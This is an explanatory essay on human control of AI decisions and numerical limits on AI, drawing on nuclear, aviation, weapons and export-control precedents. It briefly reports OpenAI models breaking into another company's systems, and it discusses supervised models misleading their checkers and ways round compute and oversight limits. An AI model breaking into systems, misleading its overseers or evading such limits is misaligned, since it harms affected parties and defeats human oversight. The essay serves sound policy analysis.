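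Outsiders can't verify any of these promises. The software is secret, and a government that showed it to a rival might reveal how to attack it. Even an honest inspection would show only how the system worked that day, since officers could later switch on an automatic mode in a crisis. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed limits on AI in nuclear operations and no active talks on enforcing the principle. About 40 years after Perimeter entered service, specialists still disagree about whether it needed a person.

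### Why leaders kept this decision

Political leaders had an obvious reason to reserve the launch decision for people, because an automatic system would have taken away their own most important power, including the power not to retaliate. The Soviet leadership controlled nuclear weapons tightly from the start, and for years kept the warheads apart from the missiles.

A mistaken launch would also have destroyed the country that made it. If an automatic system had a 0.1% chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 40 years would be about 4%. If leaders thought a mistaken launch was as bad as an enemy's first strike, such a system would be worth having only if it cut the yearly chance of a first strike by more than 0.1 percentage points. Since both sides had weapons that could survive an attack, the system could hardly have reduced that chance by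 so much.

Few other decisions favor human control as strongly as a nuclear launch. Suppose a machine makes a mistake in a share *e* of cases, each mistake costs *L*, and having a person check each case costs *c*. If the person catches every mistake, checking is worthwhile when *eL* is greater than *c*. In a nuclear launch, *L* is enormous and checking doesn't reduce sales. For a company whose AI agent handles $50 refunds, a $5 check pays for itself only if the agent gets more than 10% of them wrong. For a $5 million payment, the same check is worthwhile if the agent errs more than once in a million payments. Companies therefore have good reason to keep people in charge of a few large decisions and to automate thousands of small ones.

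The wish to keep power gives executives little reason to keep decisions from AI agents. A chief executive who replaces a clerk with an agent gives up no power, because the clerk was already making those decisions. The executive may even gain some, since an agent can't resign or join a union. Many customers also buy agents because the agents work without supervision, so requiring constant approval would remove much of what they pay for.

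In AI research, managers may want to choose a project's goals and leave the experiments to agents. A failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, but the worst mistakes can harm other people, as when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. A developer that ignores those harms will use too few checks. If 100 agents each proposed an experiment every ten minutes, a single supervisor would have six seconds to review each one. Hiring more supervisors or slowing the agents would give a rival laboratory time to catch up.

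Decisions in war are the hardest to keep from machines. A general may want to decide when to attack without approving every shot. If an autonomous drone picks the wrong target, the victims are often civilians on the other side, so the army that sent it may suffer little. Waiting for approval can also be dangerous. Some guns that defend warships can fire automatically because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond, and a drone that needs permission to attack can't do so when the enemy jams its radio link. Leaders who would never automate a nuclear launch may therefore automate much of an ordinary battle.

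### Two pilots

Passenger aviation is a better precedent for businesses because airlines would save money by employing fewer pilots. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. They hoped this might eventually lead to flights with a single pilot on board.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study on whether either arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that, with current cockpits, equal safety for a single pilot "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The researchers concluded the same about leaving one pilot alone during the cruise. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as tiredness, drowsiness, sudden illness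 and the loss of a colleague who can catch mistakes.

Two pilots remain the rule because EASA expected supporters of smaller crews to demonstrate equal safety, and they couldn't. The study did not find that a smaller crew would cause more crashes, so if the pilots had needed to prove that smaller crews were dangerous, the same evidence might have led to the opposite outcome. AI companies seldom have to prove anything like this before they let an agent work unsupervised.

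Pilots also have unions to defend the rule. The International Transport Workers' Federation calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in *Safety Starts With 2*. The federation's members have jobs at stake, so its opposition is weak evidence about safety, but it helps explain why the rule has lasted. Office workers whose employers adopt AI agents are rarely as well organised.

For 40 years, the United States allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna business jets, about 1,250 of them (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). In September 2026 it went back to requiring two, citing safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Inspectors can count the people in a cockpit more easily than they can make sure that every operator meets the conditions for flying with fewer.

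Cockpit crews have nonetheless shrunk over time. Airliners once carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 an American presidential task force judged that new jets would be safe without the engineer, although the main pilots' union had fought to keep a third crew member. EASA left room for another reduction if the technology improves, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes the agency's work on requirements for AI on the flight deck. The two-pilot rule is therefore a precedent for holding back until someone shows that a change is safe, but not for keeping a task from machines permanently.

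### Autonomous weapons and nominal approval

Governments have made much less progress on weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years working on an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most parties wanted binding rules, but countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the decision refers to the "elaboration" of an instrument.

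The talks are meant to settle which weapons to ban and which to allow within limits. Every decision requires consensus, so a country that values autonomous weapons can block a ban on them. Campaigners called the outcome "watered-down" and pointed out that armies are already using the technology.

Drafters will have to decide what counts as human control. Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon can't attack a specific target until that person selects and authorises it. A person "on the loop" can stop an attack, but the weapon can attack without permission. If the weapon acts within a second or two, the person may have little chance of stopping it in time.

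Even when a human must approve a decision, the approval can become a formality. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, argues that AI will leave commanders less time to think and may limit them to options the software has chosen. People under stress also tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target that software had picked in Gaza. The Israeli army said its analysts had to examine targets independently.

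Soviet officers were good at catching errors partly because they didn't trust their equipment. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed. An officer whose AI system has been right 10,000 times in a row will find it much harder to ignore the next recommendation. Better AI could therefore make fewer mistakes but leave people less likely to catch them.

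Kimball recommends technical "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation, along with regular reports and independent audits. He also wants countries to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Giving up those plans would probably do more than another promise of human control, because it could give leaders hours to question a machine's advice that they may have to accept if they have only five minutes.

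### Tools instead of agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants to limit autonomy across AI as a whole. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at intellectual tasks). A system with all three at the level of the best humans could replace people entirely, and Aguirre believes a much more capable one would be impossible to control.

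Under the "tool AI" proposal, developers could build powerful systems that lack at least one of three properties: high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Protein-design software can excel at a single task, a general assistant can help with almost anything under a person's supervision, and a driverless car can act alone within a limited job. Aguirre expects such tools to speed up science and improve medicine without replacing the people who use them.

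To enforce this, governments would cap the computing power used to train and run AI. Companies that built highly autonomous, general and capable systems would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of safer tools would have some legal protection. Aguirre would allow more autonomous systems once people understood how to control them and had agreed to build them.

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize call the choice between tools and agents "false". For example, a better vacuum cleaner helps a human cleaner, but someone still has to be in every room, while a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. More generally, if a person must still spend a tenth of the time a job used to take, tools can raise that person's output at most tenfold. Barnett and colleagues expect companies that use agents to win because agents have no such limit.

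Competition is a strong reason to doubt that companies will voluntarily choose tools over autonomous agents, but a weaker reason to doubt that a law could make them. Regulators don't let airlines fly with one pilot, even though an airline that did so would have lower costs than its competitors. The argument is stronger between countries, because Europe can refuse to admit aircraft that break its rules but can't stop a foreign government from using autonomous agents in its own laboratories and armed forces.

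Drago thinks tools might compete with agents even without a ban. Workers who fear losing their jobs will pay for AI that keeps them useful, and a few talented researchers could steer the technology in that direction. Drago warns that the researchers need to start soon, while ordinary people still have money to spend. If too many people lose their jobs first, tools could become like nuclear power in the United States, feasible but too expensive to compete. A weakness of this argument is that employers, not workers, usually decide whether to automate a job, and they can choose an agent if it costs less than a worker with a good tool.

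Carlsmith thinks restraint can steer AI towards safer designs, but expects the trade-offs to "bite harder" than people who favor approaches like Aguirre's tend to hope. The trade-offs have probably become more severe since Aguirre published his proposal in March 2025, because many more customers now rely on agents.

### Is autonomy a better line than capability?

Limiting AI's autonomy can preserve more of its value than limiting its capability. Moonshot had to weaken its model to make it less useful to hackers, whereas a company that limits autonomy can leave a model's skills intact and require a person to approve its actions. Requiring approval also makes someone responsible. If an agent wipes a hospital's records, investigators can ask who approved the action and what that person knew.

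However, autonomy is easy to restore. An agent may use the same weights as a supervised assistant, and a programmer can connect the model to other software and let it act without asking permission. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. Inspectors can't tell from outside a data centre whether people are approving the work done there, and approval records don't show whether anyone read what they approved.

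A supervised model can also be dangerous. It could help its owner seize power, or it could mislead the people who are supposed to check it. Their approval offers less protection the more persuasive the model is and the harder its work is to understand. A limit on autonomy therefore depends on supervisors being able to judge the model's work, which becomes harder as the model becomes more capable.

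Human approval is most useful for a small number of decisions with very large consequences, where a named person has time to think and something to lose. Launching a nuclear weapon is one such decision, and starting the largest AI training runs or giving an agent control of a power grid might be others. A limit on autonomy would be a poor substitute for a limit on training as a way to prevent superintelligence, because a developer could remove the need for approval in an afternoon but could not train a frontier model that quickly. Aguirre's own proposal likewise relies on caps on computing power to keep developers from building the most dangerous combination.

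## Numerical limits in arms control and export control

A cap on computing power would be a numerical limit, and governments have written such limits into treaties, mostly on weapons, for about a century. From the 1980s the United States also used numerical limits to decide which computers its companies could sell abroad.

A workable limit applies to a quantity that rises and falls with the danger. Other countries must be able to measure that quantity, and the rules have to allow for measurement errors, or rivals will accuse honest countries of cheating. If the technology is changing, the parties also need a way to revise the limit. Few of the limits below met all these requirements.

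### Battleships

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed that no battleship would exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. They also capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. These ratios roughly matched the strength the navies already had. But the three largest navies had planned big expansions, and they scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. For the next 14 years none of the three started a new battleship, apart from two that the treaty allowed Britain.

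Rivals could see what shipyards were building, but they couldn't weigh a finished ship, so each government reported the weight of its own ships. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and the British found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers.

The 1922 treaty limited the size of cruisers but not how many a country could build. Navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum size, and a conference in 1927 failed to stop this. The United States, Britain and Japan didn't cap their cruiser fleets until 1930. The 1922 treaty also let navies add aircraft carriers and convert some of their unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into them. Two of the six carriers that Japan later sent to attack Pearl Harbor, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, were converted this way. The treaty didn't count ships under 10,000 tons as carriers, so Japan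 designed another carrier, *Ryujo*, to weigh 8,000 tons.

Japan resented its lower ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the next year Japan began building *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

### Missile launchers

Alongside the ABM Treaty in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement, usually called SALT I, that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each side could easily check the other by counting its missile silos and submarines by satellite.

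But satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I didn't limit warheads. The United States had begun fitting missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. By 1975 the Americans had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, which counted as 550 launchers under SALT I but could hit 1,650 targets.

The extra warheads arguably made the danger worse by rewarding a first strike. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up two missiles to destroy one, and gains nothing by striking first. If every missile carries ten, one missile can destroy five others and the 50 warheads on them. This change was already under way before SALT I, but once both sides had frozen their launchers, adding warheads was the obvious way to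 expand.

SALT I expired in 1977, though both governments said they would keep to it. Its successor, SALT II, limited missiles with multiple warheads and counted each missile as carrying the most warheads its type had carried in tests. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both sides roughly observed its limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986.

### Underground explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country checked the other's tests by measuring the shock waves they sent through the earth.

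Seismologists convert the magnitude of a shock, *m*, into the power of the explosion in kilotons, *Y*, with the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*, where *a* and *b* depend on the rock. American scientists knew these values best for their own test site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sat above colder rock, so the same explosion registered about 0.35 units higher. If *b* is 0.75, an analyst who ignores that difference will overestimate the explosion by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440.

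American officials made some allowance for the geology, but many seismologists thought the allowance was too small. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and seismologists outside government disputed the evidence.

Random errors were easier to handle. The two countries had agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. By the late 1980s seismologists thought they could estimate the yield of a Soviet test to within a factor of about 1.5, with 95% confidence, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons might look like anything from 100 to 225. If analysts treated only estimates above 225 as violations, they would rarely accuse an honest country, but they would miss a 200-kiloton test about 70% of the time. Five such tests would give them roughly an 80% chance of catching at least one. But more tests would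 not correct a mistake about the rock, because every estimate would be wrong in the same direction.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. They ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990 with new rules for such measurements, but hardly used the rules, because the last Soviet test took place that year and the last American one in 1992. The treaty's 150-kiloton limit had ended very large tests in 1976. Both sides gave up little by accepting it, because they could go on developing smaller warheads.

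### Iran's uranium

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed for 15 years to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride. That amount contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, of which only 7.4 kilograms is uranium-235 at 3.67% enrichment. This is less than a third of the IAEA's 25-kilogram significant quantity, so Iran could not have made a bomb even from its entire legal stock.

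The deal also limited Iran's centrifuges, which slowed the rate at which it could produce more enriched uranium. The United States estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. With the extra time, inspectors could take weeks to confirm a violation and still leave other governments time to respond. Besides its usual checks, the IAEA used electronic monitors to measure enrichment.

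Unlike the other limits, the limit on enriched uranium required Iran to make a deep cut. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of it to Russia, and other countries lifted sanctions in return. The uranium limits took effect in January 2016, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to them.

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, objecting that it left out Iran's missiles and that its limits would expire. Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019 and began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The uranium limits had been easy to check and had a generous margin, but they held for only three and a half years because the United States no longer wanted the deal.

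### New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, counted warheads directly. From 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, with no more than 700 missiles and bombers in service. A separate limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, including those out of service, so that neither side could keep a large reserve ready to load.

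Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors at a missile base chose one missile and counted its warheads under covers, without learning how the warheads worked. Every missile had its own serial number. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the factory, so the United States knew when to watch by satellite.

The count was still incomplete. Each bomber counted as one warhead even though it could carry 16 to 20, so 50 bombers would count as 50 warheads but could carry at least 800. Both countries usually kept their bombers' weapons in storage, where inspectors had no right to count them. The treaty also left out other stored warheads and all short-range ones.

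Verification collapsed before the treaty's limits ended. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The following month, Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces.

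In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia promised to stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. An American official, Thomas DiNanno, complained that the treaty had ignored Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal.

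By August the two governments were not holding talks on the matter, according to a source in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has always refused three-way talks on nuclear cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. A limit based on existing arsenals would put China in a position much like the one Japan disliked after 1922.

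No treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons in 2026. The same was true between 1977, when SALT I lapsed, and 1994, although Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes 2026 as the first time since 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union still observed informal limits for almost nine of those years, so Russia's promise to keep within the old limits has some value. But without inspections, each government has to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other is complying. Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes both countries as apparently poised to deploy more weapons.

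### American limits on computer exports

The closest precedent for a cap on AI's computing power is the American attempt to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons designers. A country with data from past nuclear tests can use such a computer to simulate explosions, so it needs fewer new tests. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the controls worked until the mid to late 1980s. Supercomputers were difficult to buy secretly because they were large, manufacturers built very few, and buyers needed the manufacturers' help long after the sale.

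By the early 1990s officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and companies needed a licence to export one rated above 195 MTOPS. By 1993 this limit covered American companies' desktop engineering workstations. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) covers the years that followed. The figures below for 1996 onwards apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

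| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

A typical new desktop computer in 2004 was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many home computers would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit. The government had to either raise the limit or regulate ordinary consumers.

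The limit doubled about every ten months, faster than the best computers were improving. Between June 1993 and November 2001 the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer rose about 120-fold, while the limit rose almost a thousandfold by January 2002. Some of that increase made up for a limit of 195 MTOPS that was already too low in 1993. Lobbying also played a part. Johnston describes how computer companies campaigned for looser rules during the 1992 election and won them the following year.

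By 2002 the law required the president to justify each increase to Congress by showing what foreign companies could supply, what armed forces could do with such machines, and how this would affect American security. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined the last increase in the table, which began with a letter from a computer industry group. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report and found that only one was making such a server. Officials had not studied foreign supply because, they said, the industry had made its case informally. GAO also found little analysis of military uses. The procedure for revising the number was sensible, but officials largely followed the industry's forecast.

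The industry's better argument was that buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found clusters rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS, built from parts that needed no licence, when the limit was 28,000. The State Department concluded that the controls could no longer work. However, a Defense Department analysis found that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful machine, and staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that clusters were harder to run than to build. Clusters helped most when the buyer could split the work into parts that needed little communication with each other.

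Enforcement was also weak. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at a nuclear weapons laboratory, then moved them to a commercial centre after two years of negotiation. Until 1998, China did not allow American officials to check how buyers were using their computers, and in January 2002 the officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections.

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS rated clusters of cheap processors as equal to the specialised machines that mattered most for national security. It also counted low-precision arithmetic, which any home computer could do quickly for sound and video. The new measure counts only high-precision calculations and multiplies their speed by 0.9 for vector processors,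 which work on long lists of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other kinds. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted calculations a second, so a vector machine needed a licence above 0.83 trillion actual calculations a second and an ordinary cluster above 2.5 trillion.

The new measure was a better guide to what a weapons designer could do, but governments still had to revise the limit regularly, and by 2018 they had raised it to 29 trillion. Officials had chosen the measure with weapons design in mind, and it was a poor guide to the dangers of AI because it left out the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips now use for most of their work.

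### How much restraint the numbers bought

Governments and companies tended to shift their effort to whatever a limit did not cover, but how much this weakened the limit depended on how good a substitute they found. Cruisers could not do everything a battleship could, so the Washington treaty still saved its members a great deal of money and prevented a battleship race among them. An extra warhead on an old missile is about as destructive as the same warhead on a new one, so SALT I did little to limit the damage either side could do. Clusters of computers fell between these cases and became better substitutes as engineers learned to use them.

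Limits near existing levels were easier to agree on than cuts. When New START took effect, Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads, which was already below the treaty's limit, though it had seven years to comply. Such limits can still prevent a large buildup if countries are about to expand, as the naval powers were in 1922. Iran accepted a deep cut, but other governments lifted sanctions in return.

Rapid progress is harder to handle, because it makes a limit outdated even though the technology it covers may still be dangerous. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, a limit set at ten times the speed of an ordinary machine will cover ordinary machines within five years. Officials can then regulate everybody or raise the limit, but raising it also lets rivals buy the machines that worried officials originally. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer rated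 at 958 MTOPS, and by 1996 a civilian buyer in China could get one seven times as powerful without a licence.

The limits that lasted longest mostly covered large objects that changed slowly. The Washington treaty held back battleship building for about 14 years. New START kept American and Russian deployed warheads near or below its limit for most of its 15 years, with inspections for the first nine. NTI credits it and earlier treaties with helping cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, although the end of the Cold War would probably have reduced the stock anyway. The computer controls achieved most in the decade or so when supercomputers were rare. They still delayed some sales in the 1990s, and GAO found in 2002 that countries of concern had had trouble building the most powerful machines themselves. But by then the government was raising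 the limit almost every year.

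## Numerical limits on AI

Anyone designing a limit on AI would face the same rapid progress that outpaced the American limit on computer exports, and would also have to choose what to measure. Laws and proposals so far have measured the compute used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, or how quickly AI capabilities grow.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, unless the developer can show otherwise. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s could do that much computation in about 28 hours. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is not a cap, because the developer may still train and sell the model.

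The Commission can change the number, and can impose the same duties on a smaller model that it considers just as capable. The count also includes the compute used to refine a model and generate artificial training data, so developers gain nothing by moving work into those stages.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, and some with much less. He argued that much of AI's recent progress has come from better methods. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

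Developers usually keep these figures secret, and McCandlish thinks outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's. An inspector would therefore need the company's own records, or a count of its chips and the hours they ran. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more.

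### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 paper by MIRI researchers, proposes a treaty under which countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest known run. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but could carry out smaller ones freely. People could keep using existing models.

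The researchers chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a cap that is too high could be disastrous. Theirs would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, open-weight models from 2025 that took roughly four and five times more compute than the cap allows.

The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At peak speed they could do 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to do 10²⁴. The owner of one unmonitored cluster could therefore easily evade the approval rule, but would need much longer to break the ban.

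At monitored sites, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would mainly have to tell training from ordinary use. That is harder with reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good results, because much of the compute goes into running the model on practice problems, which looks like ordinary use until someone changes the weights.

Better methods could bring dangerous models under the cap within a few years, so the treaty would also restrict research on algorithms that could lead to superintelligence and research that would make cheating harder to detect. Governments would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. The restrictions are meant to be narrow, but a method that reduces the computing power needed to train a medical model may do the same for a frontier model.

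The thresholds could change after the treaty took effect. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The researchers want few parties to have a say in changes so that the treaty can adapt quickly. However, countries outside the council might come to resent limits they had no vote on, as Japan resented its naval ratio.

A model that took slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP is still almost 100 times over the treaty's cap. McCandlish's figures are therefore a bigger problem for California's threshold than for the treaty, though they suggest that better methods would also overtake a low cap sooner.

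### Reasoning after training

A training limit covers only the operations used to train a model, but a finished model can give better answers by reasoning for longer. It produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes roughly two operations for every weight the model uses. For a model that uses 100 billion weights, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first works through a million tokens of reasoning, it uses about a thousand times as much compute, and none of it counts toward the training limit.

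Many copies can also work at once. If 10,000 copies of this model each produced 100 tokens a second for a week, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. A training run of that size would need approval under the treaty.

Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor how people use models if longer reasoning made them dangerous. But he points out that such reasoning may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. In the example, 16 H100s would need more than 12 weeks at peak speed to do the same work. The treaty's limit on unmonitored chips would therefore restrain this use more than its cap on training would. Inspectors would then have to check what people were asking models to do, or allow only approved models to run, and both are more intrusive than looking for training runs.

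### What perplexity measures

Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. The model reads a text it has not seen before and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(tokenᵢ))

Here *p*(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and Σ sums the logarithms for all *N* tokens.

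Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The logarithms add up to −4.61, so the average is −1.15 and the perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.2. On average, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the last token a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1, its perplexity would be about 2.7.

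Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, which is 1.15 in this example. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Because loss is a logarithm, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the newer model gives a typical 100-token passage about 10 billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

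A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute limit because it still applies when a better pre-training method lets a company reach lower perplexity with the same chips. Developers can also measure perplexity during pre-training and stop before they exceed the limit, whereas many tests of practical skills make sense only once a model is nearly finished.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Developers would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They would also agree on ways to test models and check each other's safety claims. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date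 for it.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can become, which can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

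In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the statement as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That accurately describes OpenAI's commitments so far, though a company can hardly announce a common limit before its rivals agree to one.

Perplexity also fits the first principle poorly. Several years ago, language models were already better than people at guessing the next token but much worse at most intellectual work. A person's perplexity score is therefore not a useful benchmark for how far AI has overtaken people. Developers would have to choose a limit based on what earlier models could do at each perplexity level, and nobody can be sure what models at the next level will be able to do.

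Outsiders can't yet check the scores either, because OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for every company. The choice of text may not matter much. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested open-weight models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and found that the three sets of scores were strongly correlated.

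Comparisons between companies also depend on how each model divides text into tokens. In the four-token example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 0.01. A model that gave the text the same probability but divided it into two tokens would have a perplexity of 10 instead of 3.2. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, as long as everyone agrees to do so.

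### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks of a limit based on loss.

Pre-training loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

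| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

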